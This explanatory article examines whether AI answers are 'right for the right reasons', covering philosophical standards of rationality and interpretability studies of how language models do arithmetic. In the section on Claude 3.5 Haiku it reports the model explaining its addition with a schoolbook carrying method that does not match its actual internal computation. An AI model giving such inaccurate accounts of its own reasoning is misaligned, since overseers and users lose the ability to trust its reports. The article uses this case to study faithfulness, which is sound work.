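# Right answers from shortcut heuristics and the "right for the right reasons" standard

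## What does it mean to be right for the right reasons?

An AI system can give a correct answer without having worked it out. It may have stored the answer during training, or it may rely on a clue that tends to accompany the right answer. It may also use a heuristic, which here means a rule that favours the right answer on some inputs without fully carrying out the correct procedure. People then call the system "right for the wrong reasons", but they disagree about how much that matters. Some of the disagreement is empirical and concerns what happens inside the models. The rest is an older philosophical disagreement about whether the rationality of an answer depends on how someone reached it or only on how often that way of answering succeeds.

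Both attitudes appear in Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" because then they can trust these systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it "more interesting and more productive" to talk about what the models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. The reporter paired these remarks; the two were not debating each other. Mitchell's position is also less strict than the quotation suggests. She said the importance of the inner process varies, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows which statistical associations AlphaFold relies on, but they seem to work.

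This problem is no longer limited to weak systems that work only on easy questions, though a few years ago it might have been. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie at distance exactly 1 from each other. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than $n$, at most as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Most experts probably believed him. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. Its proof constructs, for infinitely many $n$, sets of points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. The true growth rate is still unknown, since the best upper bound remains the $n^{4/3}$ of 1984.

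### The stopped clock

*Knowledge*, an OpenStax textbook chapter, retells Bertrand Russell's 1948 example, the standard philosophical case of a right answer reached badly. A man looks at a stopped clock that he thinks is running, and he happens to look at the one moment of the afternoon when it shows the correct time. He now has a true belief about the time, but Russell denies that this is knowledge. If the clock has always been reliable, the man even has decent grounds for his belief, but he is still right by luck.

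The stopped clock example persuades almost everyone, partly because three separate things are wrong at once. The position of the hands is no longer connected to the time of day, the man falsely assumes the clock is running, and he would have been wrong had he looked five minutes later. People who ask for "right reasons" may have any one of these problems in mind.

Being right for the right reasons can mean that an answer depends on the right features of the input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) addresses this sense of the standard. A model may instead depend on a spurious feature, which correlates with the right answer in the data but has no proper bearing on it. In one version of the paper's method, an expert marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training penalizes the model if small changes in those parts would change its output. On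 several datasets, the resulting models did much better when test conditions differed from training conditions.

Requiring the right procedure is a stricter standard, since a system can use all the relevant information and still combine it badly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that errors in a chain of reasoning can cancel out, and that a score based on final answers cannot distinguish such chains from sound reasoning. How often this happens seems to vary a lot with the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which used another AI model as the grader, found that correct answers with invalid written solutions were extremely rare on a set of mathematics problems but frequent when models had to pick the better of two responses and justify the choice. This is roughly as expected, because it is much easier to pick correctly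 between two options by luck than to guess the answer to a problem with thousands of possible answers.

The remaining demand is that the answer would still have been correct if the case had been slightly different. *Fact-Tracking Belief and the Backward Clock* (2018) sets out two such conditions from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A belief is sensitive if, roughly, the person would not hold it if it were false. It adheres to the truth if it would still be true were the person to hold it in slightly different circumstances. The man at the stopped clock fails the sensitivity condition, because at 4:35 he would still believe that it is 4:30.

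Correctness can be fragile in this way even when the features and the procedure are sound. OpenStax describes another case, in which Henry drives through a film set full of barn facades, looks at the single real barn and thinks "that is a barn". His eyesight is fine and he infers nothing from a false premise, but he would have been wrong if he had looked at the next building instead.

School fractions show all three demands coming apart. Suppose four pupils have to reduce 16/64, and all of them write 1/4, which is correct.

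Ana crosses out the 6 on top and the 6 below. Her answer depends on the right features, the digits of the fraction, but the procedure is nonsense. On 16/65 it would give her 1/5, when 16/65 does not reduce at all. (Among proper fractions with two-digit numbers, her trick works on 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, and nowhere else.)

Ben has memorized a table that gives the reduced form of every fraction with two-digit numbers. Each entry is a memorized pattern, a stored link between an input and an output. He can answer correctly for any fraction in the table without reducing it, but he can't answer for fractions with three-digit numbers.

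Cleo copies from the best pupil in the class. She never looks at the fraction, so she uses the wrong features and has no real procedure for working out the answer. Her answer stays right however the teacher changes the fraction, but not if the teacher changes the seating so that she can no longer copy from that pupil.

Dov finds the largest number that divides both 16 and 64, which is 16, and divides both by it. This is a general algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer on every input of its kind, including inputs the pupil has never seen. But Dov is half asleep and makes a mistake on every other question, and he happened to get this one right.

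Ben and Cleo show that saying an answer "would still be right if things changed" means little without specifying the changes. Ben would still be right if given new two-digit fractions. Cleo would still be right with new fractions of any size, but only if she stayed in her current seat. Dov shows that having the right procedure doesn't guarantee right answers either. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Such a system would follow Dov's method without the mistakes he makes when tired.

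### Judging an answer, a system or a belief

It also matters whether we are judging the answer, the system or a person's belief. The unit distance result is a good example because these three judgments rest on quite different evidence.

The answer is very well supported. A proof contains its reasons, so mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the machine that produced it. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a simplified version of the disproof that they had verified themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) then reports a 14,831-line version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. That version assumes two older theorems, as does a separate Lean version of about 33,000 lines.

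None of this shows much about the system. One valid proof is not enough to establish how often the model produces valid proofs, so OpenAI had to measure its models' success rate on the problem separately, using varying amounts of computation. Even a high success rate would cover only that one problem. The proof also does not explain why the model took the approach it did. Alon and colleagues remark that the original argument built its number fields with one type of tower when another would have been a little simpler. The reason is unclear to them, and the only hint is a line in the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its final answer, about possible "nuisances" with the simpler type.

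The standard also applies to people who believe the result. Someone who has followed the proof and someone who believes whatever AI companies announce may hold the same true belief, but only the first has good reasons for it. Many real cases fall in between. Liam Price, who has used chatbots to solve several Erdős problems, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he lacks the mathematics to verify the solutions. He has a fresh copy of the chatbot check the work, and a collaborator helps him find mathematicians who will check it properly. Once they have, his confidence is reasonable because it rests on their competence, even if none of them knows what happened inside the chatbot.

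This point narrows the disagreement between Mitchell and Bubeck. Bubeck is mostly talking about answers in fields where someone can verify them, while Mitchell wants systems that people can trust outside those fields too, where a user may have little to go on except the system itself.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Herbert Simon noted that economists and psychologists used the word "rational" to mean different things. He called behaviour substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

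Simon gives the example of someone who wants the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements, and who knows the price and composition of every food. Given that goal, he says, there is only one substantively rational solution, and it doesn't matter how the person arrives at it. The procedural standpoint focuses on the method for finding the diet and how much computation it needs. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) complained that economists had mostly studied the results of choice and neglected the process.

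More deliberation does not always produce a better result. Simon describes experiments in which people predict the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. Always saying X would be right 70% of the time, but people almost never do that. They look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, which makes them right about 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$).

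Simon thought proper deliberation could include shortcuts, so his work gives little support to the view that heuristics are irrational in themselves. For many problems, nobody can compute the best solution. No computer could check every route through a large number of cities to find the shortest, for example, so a useful theory of rationality has to be about procedures for finding good routes. Expert chess players usually consider fewer than 100 branches before a move. They rely on rules of thumb and a large memory for patterns of pieces, which Simon places at the core of their procedural rationality.

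According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), AI researchers usually call an agent rational if it maximizes expected performance on some measure, while in logic-based models in psychology, a belief is rational if a valid reasoning process leads to it.

Two standards for judging AI answers follow the same divide, though not exactly.

Applying the reliability standard means judging an answer or a system only by how often its way of answering gives correct outputs over a stated range of situations. The standard is closely related to process reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

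Applying the process standard means also asking whether the system reached its answer properly, so two systems with identical records can deserve different verdicts.

The stopped clock shows how the reliability standard differs from Simon's substantive test. If the man sets off at the right moment and catches his train, his behaviour suited his goal, so it passes Simon's test. The clock fails the reliability standard, because it is within a minute of the true time for only four of the 1,440 minutes in a day, or about 0.3%. It also fails the process standard, so it cannot help anyone choose between the reliability and process standards. The example of Ben and his table can help, at least for fractions with two-digit numbers.

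### How researchers look inside a model

Applying the process standard to an AI model takes some knowledge of its mechanism, the internal computation that causes its output. Today's language models are neural networks, programs that consist of a huge number of small calculations wired together. A neuron is one of these calculations. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function:

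$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k + b)$$

The outcome $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding later ones, and language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. A language model's input is text split into small pieces called tokens, and its output is a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

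Researchers can inspect every one of these weights, but a list of billions of numbers doesn't by itself explain how a network behaves. They therefore look for a circuit, the subset of the network's parts that accounts for its behaviour on one task. They mostly find circuits by altering parts of the network and observing the effects.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the main technique, which is to overwrite some activations during a run on one input with activations saved from a run on another, then observe the output. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo" and "The capital of Peru is" with "Lima". A researcher saves the activations from the Japan run, starts the Peru run, and replaces one component's activation with its saved value. If this shifts the model towards "Tokyo", that component carried information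 about which country the prompt named. The usual measure, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), is the change in the difference between two logits, here "Tokyo" minus "Lima". If the difference rises from −4 to +3, the patch has an effect of 7.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what the network's output depends on. Some researchers set the part's activation to zero, some set it to its average over many inputs, and some swap in its value from another input, which is nearly the same as patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) favours swapping, citing the argument that zeros and averages can push a network into states it would never otherwise be in. The network may then fail because of the unusual state rather than the missing part. To test a proposed circuit, researchers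 can ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in such a test, including which parts to ablate and what value to put in their place, and notes that earlier work combined them in many different ways.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, uses logic gates to illustrate that the direction of the intervention also matters. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, ablating one changes nothing because the other still produces it, and a researcher who ablates components one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Copying either component's activation from a successful run into a failing one would reveal its role. If the answer needs both components, ablating either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

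## How do language models get sums right?

Arithmetic suits these methods because the proper procedures for it are well known. A language model that completes "226 - 68 =" with 158 might be running a general algorithm, such as the column subtraction taught in school, or it might have memorized the answer. There are only 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, and a model with billions of weights has room to store an answer for each.

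In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested and rejected both explanations. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb whose small contributions combine to produce the answer, with no single procedure directing them.

The researchers studied four openly available models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (8B means 8 billion weights.) They gave none of the models extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt consisted of four tokens: a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. The next token had to be the answer, so the models could not write out any working. One token is enough for the answer because the Llama 3 models treat every whole number below 1,000 as a single token.

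### Finding the circuit

The team patched one component at a time, for example by putting its activation from "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 - 68 =". Then they checked how far the output had moved from the right answer $r$ (here 158) towards the other prompt's answer $r'$ (here 38):

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

$P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities that the model gives to an answer before and after the patch. If a patch raised the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowered that of 158 from 90% to 45%, the two fractions would be 3 and 2, and the effect would be 1.5. A patch that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

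Only a few attention heads mattered. The most general ones each copied one item (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position, where the model produces its answer. In Llama3-8B, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Neurons did most of the remaining computation. A simple classifier could read the correct answer accurately from the model's activations only at the final position in layer 16 of 32 or later. This suggests that neurons in the second half of the network write the answer there.

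To test the circuit as a whole, the team set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated a faithfulness score:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $c$ is the circuit on its own, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component set to its average. $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it equals 1 whenever the correct answer has the highest logit. The circuit in Llama3-8B scored 0.96 on average over the four operators, with multiplication lowest at 0.90.

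Nikankin and colleagues write that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, which slightly overstates the result because the score measures logits rather than correct answers. If $NL(\emptyset)$ were 0.5, a circuit that lifted the correct answer to 98% of the highest logit on every prompt would also score 0.96, since $(0.98 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.96$, yet it would get every sum wrong. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. The score means that most of the push towards the right answer comes from the circuit, but it is not a success rate.

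Patching neurons one at a time narrowed the search further. The team could keep just 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, and still get high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operator. The operators share some of these neurons. On average, 54% of the neurons that mattered for either of two operators mattered for both.

### What a single neuron contributes

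One of these neurons, in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, fires strongly on subtraction prompts whose result is between 150 and 180. Its outgoing weights raise the logits of the tokens for numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =", it therefore slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, but it also raises the logits of wrong answers such as 157 and 171.

Other neurons fire when a number leaves a particular remainder on division. One of these fires when the result of a subtraction is a multiple of 8. Some neurons fire when certain digits appear in certain places, and others when the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction raises the logit of 0. Still others respond to only one of the two numbers. These often don't promote any sensible answer themselves and seem to supply information to later neurons.

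A made-up example shows how such crude rules can single out one number. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178, but of these the third raises only that of 158. The logit of 158 ends up highest even though no single neuron computed the answer. In the real model, far more neurons take part, and their effects vary in strength.

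These rules are better than Ana's trick of crossing out the sixes in 16/64. Her trick is invalid arithmetic that happens to give the right answer, whereas "the result lies between 150 and 180" is true of 226 − 68. A neuron can only implement that rule by combining information about both numbers. It should also respond to 300 − 130 and 175 − 10, so in effect it does a rough subtraction.

The team matched 91% of the top neurons to rules like this. They first drew up a list of heuristic types by eye from activation patterns, then automated the matching. If a rule covers, say, 5,000 of the possible prompts, the program takes the 5,000 prompts on which a neuron contributes most. The neuron gets that rule's label if the rule covers at least 60% of them.

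The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because a 60% overlap leaves plenty of room for a neuron to do something else, and the list contained many rules for it to match: ranges of several lengths, remainders for eleven different divisors, and many kinds of digit patterns. The paper also warns that people chose these categories and that the model may divide up the work differently. Most of the neurons have a recognizable tendency, but to show that these tendencies produce the answers, the team had to interfere with the neurons.

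### Switching the heuristics off

For each type of heuristic, the team drew up two lists of 100 sums that Llama3-8B had got right, one of sums that fitted the heuristic and one of sums that did not. If the heuristic was "the first number is even", for example, "226 - 68 =" would go on the first list. They then set every neuron of that type to zero. Accuracy fell further on the sums that fitted, by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%.

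That leaves about two sums in three correct. One reason is that the neurons are imprecise, so a neuron that usually fires when the first number is even may not fire for 226. The other is that each sum draws on several types of heuristic, and the remaining types can often produce the right answer by themselves. The logic gates illustrated this difficulty with ablation.

So the team also tested individual sums. For each one, they used the two numbers and the correct result to determine which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. Similar tests on the other three models gave similar results. This is the best evidence in the paper because it shows that the labels, though loose, predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

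It is weaker evidence for the claim that nothing directs the neurons, because an orderly procedure built from the same parts would also break down if someone removed the parts it needed.

A general algorithm, correctly carried out, would not make mistakes, and all four models do. Nikankin and colleagues report these accuracies for numbers from 0 to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Overall |
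|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 88% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% | 37% |

The two older models' division scores overstate their ability, because the task ignores remainders and half of the division prompts have the answer 0. Both models do very poorly on subtraction. The team looked for circuits only on prompts that a model answered correctly. This keeps out noise, but it means that Pythia's subtraction circuit describes what happens in only about one case out of 25.

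To find out why Llama3-8B fails on some sums, the team compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. More neurons applied to the failed sums than to the successful ones, contrary to the team's first suspicion that too few heuristics applied to the failures. But the total push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker, on average, for the failures. This doesn't explain much, because if these neurons supply most of that push, a weaker push is nearly the same thing as getting the sum wrong.

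The team also asked whether the bag of heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They used copies of Pythia that its developers had saved and published at many stages of training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with what the paper calls good arithmetic performance, to the final step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, neurons that also belonged to the final bag supplied on average 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to accuracy. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The team found no sign that the bag had replaced a different method after step 23,000, though Pythia never became good at arithmetic.

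### A rough size and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the sum's approximate size, another works out its last digit exactly, and the model then combines the two.

When the model adds 36 and 59, the rough path estimates that the sum is near 92. The last-digit path uses a memorized pattern that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. So the model relies on memory, but what it has memorized resembles the one-digit addition table that people memorize, and it doesn't need a separate entry for 36 + 59.

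The component for "6 plus 9" also becomes active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a journal citation, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal started. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the component supplies the last digit. A pattern that only linked the text "36+59" to "95" could not have this effect on a citation.

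When a user asks Claude how it got 95, it gives the schoolbook explanation: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The researchers found no such steps in the mechanism. If the model works this way, it doesn't need to carry, because the rough path handles the size of each number as a whole, without splitting it into tens and ones. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to calculate directly, without such guidance.

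The model's answer is right and its explanation describes a valid method, so an examiner who saw only the text would give both full marks. This is a good reason not to judge the process by the model's own account. The evidence about the real process is also incomplete. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it reveals may be an artifact of the tools. The unobserved part could include a carrying step, but that step would have to exist alongside the two paths, since altering them in experiments alters the output.

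### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (a close relative of the Llama model above) all add with a recognizable mathematical algorithm.

They began with how the models represent numbers. When they fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and examined its activations after the first layer, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99 they also found a component that rises roughly in a straight line. They added a period of 100, since we count in tens, and described the whole as a generalized helix:

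$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}, \quad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values to the model's thousands of activation values. Each period works like a dial with one hand. For the number 36, the hand points to 6 on the dial that goes round every 10 numbers and to 36 on the dial that goes round every 100.

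Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a curve can be fitted to almost anything. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in either the model's real activation for the right number or an imitation built from the helix formula. The real activation raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34, and the imitation raised it by 7.21. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

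When numbers are represented as positions on dials, adding them means adding their angles. Researchers had earlier found this procedure, the "Clock" algorithm, in small networks trained only to add on a fixed cycle. For example, on the dial with a period of 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the dial with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

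In GPT-J, attention heads (mostly in layers 9 to 14) bring the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into a logit for the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark support each of these stages with patching experiments. But they could not work out how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that the network uses an identity from school trigonometry,

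$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$

but they were unable to isolate that calculation. The evidence that numbers go in on dials and that the sum comes out on dials is strong. The step in between, which would make this the Clock algorithm, is an inference. They also say that the Clock may be only one of several methods running together, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence than in the other models.

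### One neuron, two descriptions

The bag and the Clock conflict less than their names suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the input to each important neuron as a sum of waves, such as

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a + b - 8)\right).$$

This wave peaks whenever $a + b$ ends in 8. Nikankin and colleagues would label a neuron with this input "result ends in 8" and count it as one of the heuristics in the bag. A neuron whose input is a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at 65 would respond to sums around 65 and look like a range heuristic. The same neuron can therefore fit both the heuristic description and the dial description. Claude's two paths also fit this account, since one estimates the sum's rough size and the other gives its precise position on the dial of ten, which is its last digit.

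When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the important neurons with their fitted waves, they kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave, so the waves miss something. The helix also did worse than a generic statistical summary of the activations in three other tasks: integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operators, and their list of heuristics could include what the waves miss. They had already argued that the periodic patterns found earlier in addition were only part of a more complex mechanism.

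The models were also much more accurate in one study than in the other. On sums of two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark got 80.5% accuracy from GPT-J and 77.2% from Pythia, while the earlier study got 23% and 30% on addition. The earlier study used numbers up to 300 and bare prompts, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions after finding that bare prompts worked much less well. They also noticed that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. Since they mostly saw the networks answer correctly and the earlier team mostly saw the same networks fail, it is not very surprising that Kantamneni and Tegmark's description sounds more orderly.

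Much of what remains is a dispute about whether many partial rules that fit together this well deserve to be called an algorithm.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses addition to answer questions that don't explicitly ask for a sum, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that models represent the months on a circle, so moving halfway round it would have been a natural and more direct method.

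The team showed this by patching in both directions. They copied the part of the activation that carries the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to output "February". This worked about as often as the model answers comparable month questions correctly without patching. In the other direction, they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model output 14. It never output a month name. Patching also gave different results for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September, so at this stage the model holds a plain sum that it hasn't yet reduced to a month.

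Sometimes the output was 114 instead of 14. The paper suggests that the model leaves the hundreds place undefined because it never needs it for months. This makes sense because 14 and 114 have the same position on every dial whose period divides 100. When the team counted outputs like 114 as successes, the patches from months to addition worked in over 60% of cases.

On offsets of up to a year, the model gets 82% of month questions right, and most of its mistakes occur when the answer runs past December. It gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". Yet in 63% of the tests on such failed questions, patching revealed the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In these cases the model added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, so the correct addition would not show up in a test that marks only final answers. The skill is also narrow, since the model does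 badly when asked directly for a remainder on division by 12.

Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The same neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They form clusters that each handle one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's plain-language account of its study, works through 6 + 8. For period 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0. For period 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4. For period 10, they are at 6 and 8, which add to 14 and wrap around to 4.

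These dials give the same reading for 14 and 24, so larger ones have to determine the tens digit. A dial of 100 could in principle identify a small sum by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. Goodfire thinks large dials are somewhat imprecise and the small ones help to separate neighbours such as 16 and 17.

The 28 neurons give some support to both earlier accounts. Each neuron handles a small part of the problem, as in a bag of heuristics. But the neurons divide the problem neatly by period, and the model reuses the whole set across tasks that look quite different, which is more organization than "bag" implies.

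The causal evidence has a weakness. To show that the dials matter, the team turned them to a chosen value and watched the answer change. For example, if the question asks which month is four months after March, setting the sum to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked only when the team made the signal on the dials ten times its normal strength. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the dials alone may not fully override the rest of the computation, and Goodfire calls its own story "compelling, but incomplete".

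### The same sums in digits, words and code

A model could be right for a superficial reason if its heuristics responded to how a sum is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this by giving three Llama models the same problems as bare digits, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of 2,520 multiplications right in digits, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words.

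The neurons behind the answers still overlapped across the three formats. For each format, the team ranked neurons by their effect on sums the model had answered correctly, then kept only those that appeared in all three rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Switching off the shared neurons badly damaged the computation in every format, while switching off the same number of random neurons did little. So the heuristics seem to respond mostly to the numbers, which are the right features, and much less to the notation.

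Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed run was in digits, this fixed more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations fixed almost none. They conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state rather than from separate circuits for each format.

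The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. These neurons are late in the network, at the position where the model outputs the answer, so the copied activations may already contain the answer. If they do, copying them from a run that reached 158 can make another run output 158, whatever went wrong in the second run. The test does show that the same neurons carry the answer in different formats.

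It is less clear that each shared neuron plays the same role in every format. The team labelled these neurons separately for each format, using the original study's categories. On average across the operators, only 30.6% got exactly the same labels in all three formats, though 53.9% did for addition. Many neurons have several labels, and partial agreement was common. Pairs of formats averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical labels. Some of the mismatch may come from the 60% threshold, since a neuron near it can gain or lose a label without changing much.

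### Single tokens and unwritten steps

In the experiments on open models, a number such as 226 enters the network as one token. To subtract column by column, the model first has to recover the digits 2, 2 and 6 from its representation of the whole number. Nikankin and colleagues say that a similar analysis might lead to different conclusions for models that split numbers into single digits. Google's Gemma-2-9B does this, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need additional algorithms to combine the digits. The bag of heuristics could therefore result partly from how the models studied split up text.

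The experiments also test a kind of mental arithmetic, in which the model has to produce the answer at once, and the open models involved are small or fairly old by today's standards. A model that writes out its working faces a different task, because it can break a long sum into one-digit steps and reread the digits it carried. The heuristics might still handle each step, while the written procedure keeps the steps in order. Tracing such an answer from start to finish was not feasible when Anthropic published its study in March 2025. Understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and the reasoning traces of newer models were already thousands of words long.

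## Where does a collection of heuristics end and an algorithm begin?

In the made-up example of 226 − 68, a range, a last digit and a remainder were enough to determine the answer exactly. Ten rules for the last digit, three for the remainder on division by 3 and ten for ranges of 30 numbers (0 to 29, 30 to 59 and so on) can identify any whole number from 0 to 299 in the same way. If all 23 rules respond correctly to the two numbers in the problem, the collection never makes a mistake. So even if each part of a system only approximates the answer, the whole system may still compute it exactly.

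Three other properties might separate a bag of heuristics from an algorithm. The first is coverage, since an algorithm should give the right answer on every input of its kind. The second is growth, or whether the number of rules has to increase with the range of inputs. The third is reuse, or whether later steps build on intermediate results, as each column in written addition uses the carry from the column before.

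These tests can give conflicting results. Ben's table covers every two-digit fraction, but it needs a new entry for each new fraction and reuses nothing. The 23 rules also cover their whole range without reusing each other's results. How many more rules they need for a larger range depends on how someone extends them. Reaching 599 with more ranges takes another ten rules. Using remainders takes far fewer rules for the same range. 17 rules for the remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 distinguish 210 numbers, and adding 11 rules for the remainders on division by 11 raises this to 2,310.

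### Othello-GPT's local rules

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing a disc on an empty square of an 8×8 board. The new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a small network that predicts legal moves. It is built like a language model and has eight layers and 25 million weights. Its training data listed only the squares played in 20 million games of random legal moves, and never showed the board.

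The network still tracks the board. Simple classifiers can tell from its activations, with 99% accuracy, whether each square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or holds an opponent's disc. Editing these activations changes which moves the network treats as legal. It is harder to explain how the network computes the board from a list of moves.

An interim report in 2024 concluded that the Othello network probably uses many independent rules, each tied to a few squares. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the board. This bag of heuristics was the researchers' best guess, and they could not rule out that the network had also learned a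 single compact algorithm.

Two of those researchers later helped test the idea across whole layers in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to predict each neuron's activation from a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. The probability of that move fell by 5.7 percentage points where this pattern was present, and by 3.1 points where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore partly describe how the network finds the move, but the modest difference suggests that it has other ways of doing so.

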